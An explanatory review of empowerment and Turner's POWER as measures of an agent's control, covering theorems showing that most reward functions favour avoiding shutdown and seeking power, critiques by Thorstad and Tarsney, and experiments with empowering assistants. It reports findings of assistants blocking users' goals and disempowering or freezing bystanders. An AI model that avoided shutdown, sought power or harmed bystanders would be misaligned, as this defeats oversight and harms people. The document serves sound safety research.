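The sensor's resolution can determine the result even when a simulation has its own noise. Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, studied a pendulum with a motor too weak to lift it directly. Empowerment is high near the upright position because a small push there makes a large difference to where the pendulum ends up. An agent that always moved towards higher empowerment swung the pendulum back and forth, got it upright after about 13 seconds,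 and kept it balanced. The map of empowerment resembled the value function derived from a reward for reaching the top, and for this task empowerment led to much the same behaviour as an explicit goal.

However, the pendulum amplifies random disturbances to the motor as much as it amplifies the agent's own pushes. If these disturbances were the only noise, the outcome in one dimension would be g × (action + disturbance), where g is the amplification. The factor g would cancel out of the capacity, so a state where pushes have large effects would have no more empowerment than one where they have small effects. Larger effects increase empowerment only when there is also noise that the pendulum doesn't amplify, such as error in the final reading. Tiomkin and colleagues consider it essential to include this noise when comparing states. They gave it a variance of 1, with angles in radians. With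 angles in degrees, a variance of 1 would mean a sensor 57 times as precise.

Rounding is another way to set a resolution, but it can make empowerment differ between equivalent positions. In an example from Salge and colleagues, an agent moves along a line in steps of 0.2, and an observer rounds its position to the nearest whole number. From 1.0, the agent can reach 0.8 or 1.2, which both round to 1, so its empowerment is 0 bits. From 1.5, it can reach 1.3 or 1.7, which round to 1 and 2, so its empowerment is 1 bit, although the line is the same everywhere. Salge and colleagues accept such a difference only if the rounding reflects what the agent can sense. They also recommend fixing the intervals in advance instead of adapting them to each state, so that scores are comparable. Goal distributions have to be the same in every state for the same reason.

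Choosing an ever finer resolution eventually makes empowerment rank states first by the number of directions the agent controls, and then by volume. An extra direction then outweighs any amount of reach. Suppose an agent can move up to 10 metres along a line in one state, and up to 10 centimetres in any direction on a plane in another. With P = 1, the gains are 10 and 0 in the first state and 0.1 and 0.1 in the second. If the noise has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, empowerment is 6.6 bits on the line and 0.6 on the plane. If the standard deviation is a tenth of a millimetre, empowerment is 16.6 bits on the line and 18.9 on the plane. The average return for random linear goals is about 64 times higher on the line at either resolution.

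Salge and colleagues call the extreme case the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which agents that know everything and can do anything see no structure in the world, because no state offers them more than any other. They conclude that empowerment needs limits on sensing and acting, and that how to choose these limits is an open research question. Real sensors impose a limit, but it may not be a relevant one. For example, a car's sensors may register its position to the millimetre, although drivers don't need to park that precisely.

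When actions have deterministic results, we can say exactly which goals a resolution corresponds to. If we divide a line into one-millimetre intervals, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of intervals the agent can reach. Gumbel goals give the same value if each interval's utility is independent of the others. These goals treat all positions within an interval alike, but a position in the next interval may be worth far more or less. Halving the interval length also changes the goals, because utility can then change over half the distance.

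## Does averaging over many reward functions lead to empowerment-seeking behaviour?

Drawing more reward functions makes an average more precise, but it doesn't turn attainable utility into empowerment. Agents with random goals might still mostly go where empowerment is high, even though none of them wants empowerment for its own sake. The best-known results on this concern POWER, the normalised average that Turner and colleagues define for agents that collect rewards over time.

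### The definition of POWER

Let R(s) be the reward for being in state s, and let V(s) be the highest expected total reward an agent can collect from s onwards, when a reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as one now. Then

POWER_D(s) = (1−γ)/γ × average over R drawn from D of [ V(s) − R(s) ]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The remaining weights, γ, γ², γ³ and so on, add up to γ/(1−γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Dividing by this sum makes POWER a weighted average reward per step. POWER cannot exceed the highest reward available in any state, averaged over reward functions, and it reaches that maximum if the agent can get to any state in one step and stay there.

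POWER is a form of attainable utility, so the earlier proof with the faulty drinks machines applies to it. The interesting comparison is therefore in worlds where results are certain.

Turner and colleagues use an example in which an agent can enter a left room, enter a right room, or shut down, and can never go back. Each room has two states that the agent can move between. In the right room, it can stay in either state. In the left room, it can stay in only one of them and has to leave the other after a single step. With independent uniform rewards, POWER is 1/2 after shutdown and 2/3 in the right room. In the left room, in the state where the agent can stay, it is

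(2/3 + γ/2) / (1 + γ)

which falls from 2/3 to 7/12 as γ rises from 0 to 1. If the agent prefers the state it can't stay in, it can be there only every other step. Empowerment doesn't register this difference. In both rooms, the agent can arrange to be in either state after any given number of steps, so its empowerment is 1 bit for every horizon.

### Why most reward functions favour more options

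If an assignment of rewards makes the left room better than the right one, swapping the two rooms' rewards makes the right room better, because an agent there can copy anything it could have done on the left. Every assignment that favours the left room can therefore be paired with one that favours the right. Some assignments that favour the right room remain unpaired, so the right room is better more often.

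Turner and colleagues prove this for any two states where swapping labels turns the options of one into some of the options of the other. "Most" means that if you reassign any reward function's rewards to the states in every possible way, at least as many of the results favour the state with more options as favour the other. The theorem holds at every discount rate. A similar theorem covers which action is optimal, provided the agent can't reach the two regions in some other way. In a comment on *Alex Turner's Research, Comprehensive Information Gathering*, Turner adds that the result about optimal actions holds for every distribution of rewards, but the POWER result requires bounded rewards so that the average exists.

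Few environments have such exact symmetries. When γ approaches 1, a weaker condition is enough, because only the long-run average reward matters, not the route. We then count the cycles the agent can end up in, including staying in one state forever, but exclude those that are never strictly best. In the right room, for example, alternating between the two states is never better than staying in the better one.

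In Pac-Man, dying leads to a single "game over" state, while staying alive lets the agent reach thousands of possible cycles. Under most reward functions, it is therefore optimal in the long run not to die immediately, even though most of these functions have nothing to do with the game's score. If an agent can stop in any of 1,000 end states and their rewards are independent and identically distributed, each end state is best for one reward function in a thousand.

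This is also where POWER matches empowerment most closely. With n such end states, POWER approaches the expected maximum of n draws as γ approaches 1. Empowerment over a plan long enough to reach them all is log₂ n, if the agent can't stay anywhere else. Both rise with n, so they rank states identically.

But even when one state has more POWER than another, most agents may not want to go there. In another example from Turner and colleagues, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4, and going north-east leads to one with 2/3. By going north, the agent can end up everywhere it could by going north-east, and in other places too. But going north is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour. POWER averages how much the agent gains under each reward function, while the share of reward functions that favour an action depends only on how many give the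 agent any gain from it.

### Choices that come one after another

Turner and colleagues prefer POWER to empowerment partly because n-step empowerment requires an arbitrary horizon and may not converge as the horizon grows. Suppose a traveller visits one of two towns every morning and has to return home every evening. Empowerment is 1 bit for an odd number of steps and 0 bits for an even number, so it never converges. POWER with uniform rewards approaches 7/12, the average of the expected rewards for the better town (2/3) and home (1/2).

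Their other objection is that empowerment depends only on where the agent is at the end of its plan, so it can fail to measure control over the route. For example, suppose an agent at X chooses one of two states for its first step and one of two states for its second, and the options for the second step are the same whatever it chose first. An agent at Y chooses one of two routes, each with its own first and second state, so its first choice also determines its second state. At both X and Y, empowerment is 1 bit for one step and 1 bit for two.

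In the next case, each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly from [0, 1], and the agent's return is the undiscounted sum of two rewards. From X, the agent gets the better of two draws twice, which averages 2/3 + 2/3 = 4/3. From Y, each route is worth 1 on average and the two routes differ by 7/15 on average, so the better route averages 1 + 7/30 = 37/30, slightly less than 4/3.

Turner and colleagues suggest that measuring the capacity of the channel from policies to whole trajectories might repair empowerment. This separates X from Y, because X allows four trajectories (2 bits) and Y only two (1 bit). But trajectory capacity does not match average reward in other cases, such as a third state that offers three fixed routes.

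| State | Empowerment, 1 step (bits) | Empowerment, 2 steps (bits) | Trajectory capacity (bits) | Average best total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y, two fixed routes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.233 |
| X, two free choices | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.333 |
| Three fixed routes | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.58 | 1.350 |

The state with three routes has a lower trajectory capacity than X but a higher average reward. X's four trajectories are combinations of only four states, so their total rewards are correlated, while the three routes pass through six different states. Trajectory capacity would equal attainable utility if every trajectory had its own independent Gumbel utility, but the agent's goals would then be about whole histories rather than states.

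### Short and long horizons

In a maze where the agent can move to a neighbouring cell or stay put, the discount rate γ plays much the same role as the horizon does in empowerment. If γ is close to 0, only the next step matters. With independent uniform rewards, POWER is then about 2/3 at a dead end, 3/4 in a corridor and 4/5 at a three-way junction, and it ranks cells exactly as one-step empowerment does. Computed maps for γ = 0.01 show this pattern, with all junctions about equal wherever they are in the maze. At γ = 0.99, the highest values are in a few cells near the centre of the maze. The same shift occurs on an irregular grid of 220 cells.

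The formula for single-outcome goals shows why. If the agent wants to be in one of N cells, each equally likely, and cell x is d(x) steps away, then

POWER(s) = 1/N × [ 1 + Σ γ^(d(x)−1) ]

where the sum covers all cells except s. For γ near 0, this counts the cells within one step. For γ near 1, it ranks cells by their total distance to all the others.

For example, suppose a hall connects to four one-cell side rooms and a corridor of eleven cells. An agent in the hall has six options for its next step, including staying put, while an agent in the third cell of the corridor has only three, so the hall is better for a short-sighted agent. But the total distance to all other cells is 70 steps from the hall and 58 from the corridor cell, so the corridor cell is better for a far-sighted one. Empowerment is likewise higher in the hall over one step (2.58 bits versus 1.58) but higher in the corridor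 cell over four steps (3.58 bits versus 3.17).

Over eleven steps, the agent can reach all 16 cells from either place, so empowerment is 4 bits in both. POWER is also nearly equal. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can reach each other in one step, their POWER differs by at most (1−γ) times the range of possible rewards. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, that bound is 0.01. So over a very long horizon, an agent has almost no reason to prefer one state to another unless some of its choices are irreversible.

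### What counts as one state

To count end states, we must decide where one state stops and the next begins. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) illustrates this problem with an example called "Dreamland". Instead of shutting down, an agent can enter a network of harmless dream states and never leave. If the network is large enough, the same theorems imply that most reward functions favour going there.

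Suppose the alternative to shutdown is a room with three end states. If rewards are independent, the single shutdown state is best a quarter of the time. If Dreamland's nine states replace the shutdown state, one of them is best three quarters of the time. Empowerment changes just as strongly, from 0 bits after shutdown to 3.17 bits in Dreamland, compared with 1.58 bits in the room.

One could reply that a sensible agent would value all dream states about equally. In the extreme case, all nine have the same reward, and Dreamland is again best only a quarter of the time. But Thorstad points out that this reply abandons the counting argument, since whether an agent avoids shutdown then depends on which states it regards as similar. The three islands that share their weather raise the same problem. Rewards are "broad" only relative to a list of states, and it is a strong assumption that the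 states on that list are independent.

Thorstad also argues that permuting an agent's rewards tells us little about the actual agent, because it acts on the rewards it has. A person who helps an old woman across the street could instead have robbed her, blackmailed her or harmed her in many other ways. Most ways of shuffling the person's values among these options would favour a crime, but that doesn't mean the person nearly became a criminal. Turner and colleagues partly agree. They note that some permutations may be much more likely than others, because designers try to specify good rewards, but they think it may be hard to find permutations that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

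*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* extends the theorems above from optimal agents to many other decision procedures that one can redirect by changing a parameter, so the restriction to optimal agents is a less serious limitation than it looks. The paper also shows that the tendency to seek power gets stronger as more power is at stake.

### Do all long-term goals lead the same way?

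Jacob Cannell makes a much bolder claim in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022). He argues that as the planning horizon grows, the best plans for nearly all reasonable goals "collapse to a convergent golden path", and that empowerment estimates this path. In his view, almost everyone with distant goals should first gain knowledge, wealth, health and influence, so an AI system could help people by increasing their empowerment, without a detailed model of their values.

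A simple savings problem shows how agents with different goals can all seek wealth first. Suppose wealth grows by 5% a year, the agent can spend it all at once on its goal, and the reward is proportional to the amount spent. Waiting a year multiplies the discounted reward by 1.05γ, so the agent should spend immediately if γ is 0.9 and wait if γ is 0.99, whatever it wants to buy. At the higher value, if there is a deadline in fifty years, agents with different goals all save until then before spending. Without a deadline, waiting another year is always better, so there is no best time to spend.

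An agent that maximises empowerment also saves, but it has no reason to spend when the deadline arrives. Charlie Steiner raised this objection in the comments on Cannell's essay, arguing that an AI system that aimed to empower someone would have them accumulate resources and not use them. Another commenter worried that the system might make the person hungrier for power, since that would also increase their resources. The same commenter argued that the values least connected to empowerment are the ones that determine whether the future is good.

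Cannell replies that a highly capable system could generate wealth more effectively on its own than by brainwashing people. Cannell accepts that pure empowerment sacrifices short-term benefits and proposes adjusting the discount rate or using learned human values for the near term. This is a substantial concession, because the convergence then covers only how people acquire resources, not what they do with them.

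A longer horizon doesn't make all goals favour the same irreversible choice either. Suppose one path leads to three end states and another to two, all with independent and identically distributed rewards. An agent that cares only about the next step is equally likely to prefer either path. As γ approaches 1, the share of goals that favour the first path rises towards 60%, whereas an agent that maximises long-run empowerment always takes that path. For 99% of goals to favour one path, it would need to lead to 99 times as many end states as the other. This can happen when an agent chooses between living and dying in a game with many possible endings.

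### Agents with random desires

Two philosophers have studied how strong such tendencies are without assuming that agents add up discounted rewards. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes that an agent's desires for different possible worlds are independent and symmetrically distributed around the same average. In a one-off choice between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either. If there are three acts, and no two can lead to the same possible world, the agent has at least a 25% chance of choosing each one.

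Convergence is still possible because many plans can start with the same step. In one of Gallow's examples, an agent sees a new prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. With five prizes there are five plans, and for any two of them, each is equally likely to be the better one. But four of the five plans begin with waiting, so the agent waits on the first day 80% of the time. Waiting also leaves the agent with more empowerment, 2 bits compared with 0 after taking the first prize.

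A preference for further choices differs from a preference for survival. Gallow imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives. Agents with random desires are more likely to play than to take the safe option. An agent that maximises average empowerment is also more likely to play, because the safe option leaves it with no further choices.

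Gallow finds another tendency that empowerment can miss. If desires are normally distributed, an act is more likely to be the best if it leaves less to chance, because averaging over many possible results makes very high expected utilities rare. Gallow argues that descriptions of real outcomes should include which act the agent chose. If they do, an observer can always identify the act from the outcome, so empowerment is the logarithm of the number of acts, however random their other effects are. A choice between two coin tosses then has as much empowerment as a choice between two certain results, but with standard Gaussian utilities its attainable utility is 0.40 instead of 0.56.

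Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, makes weaker assumptions about goals. The distribution of goals must treat all outcomes alike, rule out no utility function, and almost never produce an agent that is indifferent between all outcomes. If one set of reachable outcomes contains another, an agent with goals drawn from this distribution is more likely to choose the larger set. If the smaller set lies inside the larger one without touching its boundary, the agent almost certainly chooses the larger one.

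For most pairs of reachable sets, neither set contains the other, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations can predict the more likely choice for every such distribution of goals. The proof compares two situations, illustrated here with four possible outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out any single outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of any single outcome to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

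| | Rule out one outcome | Boost one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment (bits) | 0.415 | 0.208 |
| AU, one outcome to avoid | 1.000 | 0.833 |
| AU, one favourite outcome | 0.333 | 0.500 |
| AU, independent uniform utilities | 0.600 | 0.600 |

An agent that is easy to please, because it dislikes only one outcome, prefers a situation where it can rule that outcome out, while an agent that is hard to please prefers one where it can make its favourite outcome more likely. Empowerment is twice as high in the first situation, so it predicts the first agent's choice but not the second's. If utilities are independent and uniformly distributed, average utility is the same in both situations, and agents are equally likely to choose either.

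### When the measures do converge

Tarsney's exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No goal is easier to achieve without it, so every agent that maximises expected utility likes having it at least as much as being in any other situation. With N possible outcomes, empowerment reaches its maximum of log₂ N bits only when an agent has absolute power. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive, because small changes in what an agent can bring about make only small differences to expected utility. Tarsney concludes that convergence is a useful guide to the behaviour of agents with a good chance of gaining such power, but much less useful in a world where many agents compete and seeking power is risky.

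Far from this extreme, convergence needs more assumptions. If results are certain, choices are irreversible, the agent can stay in every end state, and rewards are independent and identically distributed, then POWER ranks states as long-horizon empowerment does when γ approaches 1. Even then, this ranking describes only the average over goals. An agent with one goal goes to the end state it likes best, and takes the path with the most options only if that path leads there.

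## Does more empowerment help a person whose goals are few?

An assistant that doesn't know what a person wants could try to increase the person's empowerment, hoping to make any goal easier to reach. This works only if the person gains control over outcomes they care about, and most people care about very few of the things they could change. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give the example of someone who wants a clean room but doesn't mind where each particle of dust lies. They prove that a person with few goals needs some empowerment to reach them, but that additional empowerment can consist entirely of control over things the person doesn't care about.

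### What success requires

In the model, a person and an assistant act in the same environment for a fixed number of steps. The person pursues one of N possible goals throughout, and the assistant doesn't know which. *Goal revelation* is the mutual information between the person's goal and the trajectory (the whole sequence of states). It measures how much an observer learns about the goal from the trajectory, so it can't exceed log₂ N bits if all goals are equally likely. It is zero if the person acts the same way whatever their goal, or if their actions have no effect.

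The main theorem is a chain of inequalities:

floor set by success ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ empowerment

Directed information measures how much the person's actions influence the trajectory. Ordinary mutual information would overstate this influence, because people react to what they see. Someone who writes down every change in a randomly flickering lamp produces notes that match the lamp's history, but the notes don't affect the lamp. Directed information therefore counts only what the actions so far add to the earlier states as a way of predicting the next state:

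Σ over t of I(A₁, …, Aₜ ; Sₜ | S₀, …, Sₜ₋₁)

Empowerment here is the largest directed information that any way of acting could produce, including ways that react to events. The person's actual behaviour is one way of acting, so its directed information can't exceed empowerment. Revelation can't exceed that directed information, because the assistant doesn't know the goal, so the goal can affect the trajectory only through the person's actions. Revelation can be smaller, because those actions may also vary for other reasons, such as curiosity, and this variation affects the trajectory without revealing the goal.

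To derive the floor, suppose an observer guesses that the person wanted whichever goal the trajectory satisfies. The guess is right whenever the person succeeds. If the person fails with probability e, the observer is left with at most h(e) bits of uncertainty about whether the guess is right, plus e log₂(N − 1) bits about which other goal it could have been. Goal revelation is therefore at least

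log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1)

A person with four goals needs at least 1.37 bits of empowerment to succeed 90% of the time. With N goals, the minimum is zero if the person succeeds no more than one time in N.

Only the floor depends on the assumptions that all goals are equally likely and that no trajectory satisfies two of them. The goals "have a coffee" and "have a hot drink" would violate the second assumption. For goals such as visiting particular rooms, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make them disjoint by counting only the first room the person enters. They calculate the floor from Heitzig and Potham's measure of power, which gives the formula above when ζ = 1 and delays don't matter.

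The two drinks machines show how much the quantities can differ. Suppose a person is equally likely to want tea or coffee and presses the button for the drink they want.

| | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 88% |
| Floor (bits) | 0 | 0.471 |
| Goal revelation (bits) | 0.500 | 0.471 |
| Directed information (bits) | 0.500 | 0.471 |
| Empowerment (bits) | 0.500 | 0.471 |

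For machine B, all four quantities are equal. Machine A reveals more about the goal, but the person succeeds less often.

Like Modirshanechi and colleagues' upper bound, the chain limits how well someone with little control can do. With four equally likely goals, perfect success requires at least 2 bits of empowerment. Empowerment beyond that can't improve the person's success, and it doesn't guarantee any success.

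### Seven switches and four doors

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this with an example in which a person stands in a hall with four doors, each leading to a room, and wants to enter one particular room. There is also a board of seven switches unrelated to any goal. The assistant can either open the doors and freeze the board, or keep the doors shut and let the board work.

If the board works, the person can flip one of the seven switches or none at each step. That makes eight options per step and 8³ = 512 trajectories over three steps, so empowerment is 9 bits. If the doors are open, the person can enter any of the four rooms at the first, second or third step, or stay in the hall. That makes only 13 trajectories, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximises the person's empowerment therefore keeps the doors shut, and the person can't reach any goal.

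| | Board works | Doors open |
|---|---|---|
| Empowerment, whole trajectory (bits) | 9 | 3.70 |
| Empowerment, final state only (bits) | 6 | 2.32 |
| Goal revelation (bits) | 0 | 2 |
| Success rate | 0% | 100% |

The second row, calculated from the original definition of empowerment, shows that the result doesn't depend on counting whole trajectories. After three steps, the person can leave the board in 64 different settings but can end up in only five places. The gap in empowerment grows without limit as one adds switches or steps. If we count whole trajectories, two switches would be enough, since they allow 27. Ji and colleagues make the same point by distinguishing "controllable" from "rewarding" degrees of freedom.

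Replacing empowerment with a measure based on goals doesn't solve the problem by itself. If D gives equal weight to all 640 combinations of location and board setting, attainable utility is 0.1 with the board and 0.008 with the doors. If every final state counts as a possible goal, Heitzig and Potham's measure of power also gives 6 bits for the board and 2.32 for the doors. The doors score higher only if the measure leaves out the switches, by dropping them from the goals or by treating all board settings as the same outcome. With location as the only outcome, empowerment is 0 bits for the board and 2.32 for the doors. Choosing the measure therefore still requires knowing roughly what the person cares about, though not which room they want.

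### When the buttons are swapped

Even control over the right outcomes doesn't help a person who uses it wrongly. Suppose a person wants either tea or coffee and has one command for each. A command works 90% of the time and otherwise leads to a failure that looks the same for both. The outcome identifies the goal nine times out of ten, so revelation is 0.9 bits. Now suppose the assistant swaps what the two commands do, but the person keeps using them as before. An observer who knows about the swap can infer that someone who got tea wanted coffee, so revelation stays at 0.9 bits, but the success rate falls from 90% to zero.

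Empowerment also stays at 0.9 bits, as does the success rate of an agent that knows about the swap. Both depend only on the reachable set, which hasn't changed. The damage comes from the person's outdated habits and lasts until they learn the new commands, which might take a minute with two buttons and weeks with a keyboard. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues credit Reddy, Levine and Dragan (2022) with an earlier version of this problem, in which the keys of an assistive interface are shuffled at random. Reddy and colleagues' remedy assumes that people give less consistent commands when an interface is unintuitive. Heitzig and Potham's measure detects the swap without this assumption, provided its model of the person includes the old habits.

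In a deployed system, it is easier to measure a success rate than to model each user. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a second lower bound on goal revelation that needs only two averages from interaction logs and allows goals to overlap. The bound is the KL divergence between how often people satisfy the goal they are pursuing and how often their trajectories would satisfy a randomly drawn goal. In the example with two commands, a random goal would be satisfied 45% of the time. The bound is 0.65 bits with working commands and 0.86 bits with swapped ones, because never succeeding differs even more from chance than succeeding 90% of the time. Anyone who monitors a system this way therefore has to check the success rate too. The researchers advise against training a system on this bound, since that would corrupt the measurement.

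### How often the measures agree by chance

Both counterexamples are deliberately extreme. To test ordinary cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues used the 1,000 groups of random one-step states described earlier. The person always chose the best action for their goal. Goal revelation averaged 0.497 bits and the floor 0.274, compared with 0.585 for empowerment. Revelation was lower than empowerment partly because a person who pursues equally likely goals doesn't choose actions with the probabilities that achieve capacity. In a third of the states, two goals also had the same best action.

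Within a group, empowerment's average rank correlation with revelation was 0.75, compared with 0.58 for the floor, which ranks states by Z. The state with the most empowerment also had the most revelation in 57.8% of groups. Two random picks from 50 states would agree only 2% of the time, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues understate this agreement when they compare it to a coin flip. The disagreements were also mild, since the state with the most revelation was on average at the 98th percentile of empowerment. Agreement was weaker in larger worlds, with the correlation falling from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions.

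We can learn little about a real assistant from these figures, because every outcome was a possible goal, with no irrelevant switches, and nobody used the wrong command. Adding irrelevant switches or wrong commands could eliminate the agreement.

### Assistants that move blocks and steady a lander

Experiments with empowering assistants have mostly gone well, and in most of them the outcomes the assistant counted were close to people's goals. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) placed a simulated person on a grid with heavy blocks that only the assistant could move. The person wanted to reach a particular square, but the assistant didn't know which one. One assistant tried to infer the goal from the person's movements, and another maximised the number of distinct states the person and the blocks could end up in.

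When blocks surrounded the person at the centre of the grid, the empowering assistant helped them reach the goal in all 100 trials. Goal inference did equally well when it had only two candidate goals and one was correct, and it needed fewer steps (2.6 instead of 4.8). But its success rate fell to 50% when every square was a candidate, and to 55% when it had two candidates and both were wrong. It sometimes put a block on the goal, and the person then waited beside the block, giving no further clues. Empowerment suited this task because the person could want any square, and the assistant was trying to make more squares reachable.

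Du and colleagues also tested a copilot with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a random landing site. The copilot adjusted the player's controls but couldn't see the site. It learned from successful landings, and one version also received a small bonus for states from which random controls would lead to widely spread positions. The bonus raised the landing rate from 17% to 33%, and players found that this version kept the craft more stable.

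Here too, the goal was a position and the bonus measured control over positions, but it used the variance of the final positions instead of channel capacity. In a linear system, apart from noise, this variance is proportional to the trace of the controllability Gramian, which determines average performance on linear goals. So the experiment is better evidence for increasing how far people can reach than for increasing how many distinguishable outcomes they have.

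When the bonus was too large, the copilot hovered and prevented the player from landing. A landed craft can reach few other positions, so the player's goal was a state with little empowerment. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives a more serious example of the same conflict. After having a child, a family can travel to fewer places on holiday, but an assistant shouldn't try to stop people from having children.

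### What the person actually does

That paper's method maximises effective empowerment, which depends on how the person actually behaves. This partly solves the problem with the switches. Someone who only ever tries the doors has no effective empowerment while the doors are shut, however many switches work. They have some once the doors are open, so the assistant would open them. But if the person always wanted the same room and went straight there, their actions would be predictable, and their effective empowerment would be zero whether the doors were open or shut. The method would also still fail to detect swapped buttons.

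On the grid with two blocks, the new method eventually did about as well as AvE, though it learned more slowly. With more blocks, it did much better, while AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random. The researchers also tested both methods in Overcooked, a game where two players cook together. The assistant's partner was a simulated cook trained by imitation. In a cramped kitchen, the team scored 91 with the new method, 69 with a random assistant, 39 with one that inferred the cook's rewards, and 5 with AvE. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the assistant learned to wait until the cook put an onion in a pot and then add another to the same pot.

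Most ways of rearranging a kitchen don't affect the score. But the simulated cook's behaviour came from playing the game, so its actions were mostly relevant to preparing dishes. Effective empowerment could therefore reflect the goal without including it explicitly. These experiments didn't include real people, who might try more things or adapt to the assistant.

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to programming. Their assistant suggests code only while the next part is predictable, then lets the programmer decide how to continue. To train it, they cut off existing programs at random points and used a language model to estimate how likely each possible continuation was. The assistant learned to produce the longest piece of the original text whose probability stayed above a threshold.

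The connection to empowerment is loose. The mutual information between the programmer's next word and the later text can't exceed the entropy of that word, so a predictable word gives the programmer little empowerment. But an unpredictable word doesn't necessarily give them much. A variable's name can be as hard to predict as the choice of algorithm, so the method may stop for either, even though the name, like the irrelevant switches, usually matters far less.

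Eighteen people tried this assistant and an untrained model limited to short suggestions. Fourteen said they would rather use the empowering one. Participants accepted 8.1% of its suggestions, compared with 6.2% for the other, and deleted less of the code they had accepted. It also made about 38% fewer suggestions. In tests where another language model stood in for the programmer, the assistant's success rate was more than twice that of the best alternative when both used the small model Llama-3.1-8B.

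All the tasks were competitive programming problems, which come with tests that define success. The training programs were attempts at similar problems, so they already showed which choices programmers tend to make on them. Outcomes therefore matched goals well, but more because of the data than because of empowerment. Ellis and colleagues leave other kinds of programming, where goals are often less clear, to future work.

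Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) found that language-model agents' effective empowerment is highly correlated with their performance on web tasks. The chain of inequalities makes such a correlation likely, because an agent can't succeed at many different tasks without influencing what happens. But the correlation doesn't show that giving an agent more influence makes it succeed.

### Harm to other people

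An assistant can also leave someone else worse off while helping its user. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a bystander to a small grid with movable boxes. The user and the bystander each walk to a goal square, and a new goal appears when they arrive. The assistant works only for the user. The researchers counted a bystander as disempowered if their effective empowerment was lower than with an assistant that acted at random. Each row of the table shows how often this happened across 100 random layouts.

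| What the assistant can do | Assistant empowers the user | Assistant infers the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

In one layout, an empowering assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and then stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another, the bystander started trapped in a corner and the assistant never freed them. This counts as disempowerment because the assistant is compared with a random one, whose moves would sometimes have opened the corner. Part of the measured harm is therefore a failure to help.

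Inferring the user's goal was no safer than empowering the user, and it was much worse when the assistant could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference. The empowering assistant assumed that the bystander would move at random, so it had less reason to stop those movements.

Outcomes matched goals closely in this experiment because everyone's goals were squares on the grid. The harm arose because the assistant's objective left out the bystander. Yang and colleagues therefore tried an assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user reached fewer goals. The researchers weighted both people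 equally and say there is no correct answer about whom to favour. Another drawback of using the sum is that, in a world with irrelevant switches, an assistant could block the bystander's way and make up for it by giving them a larger board of switches.
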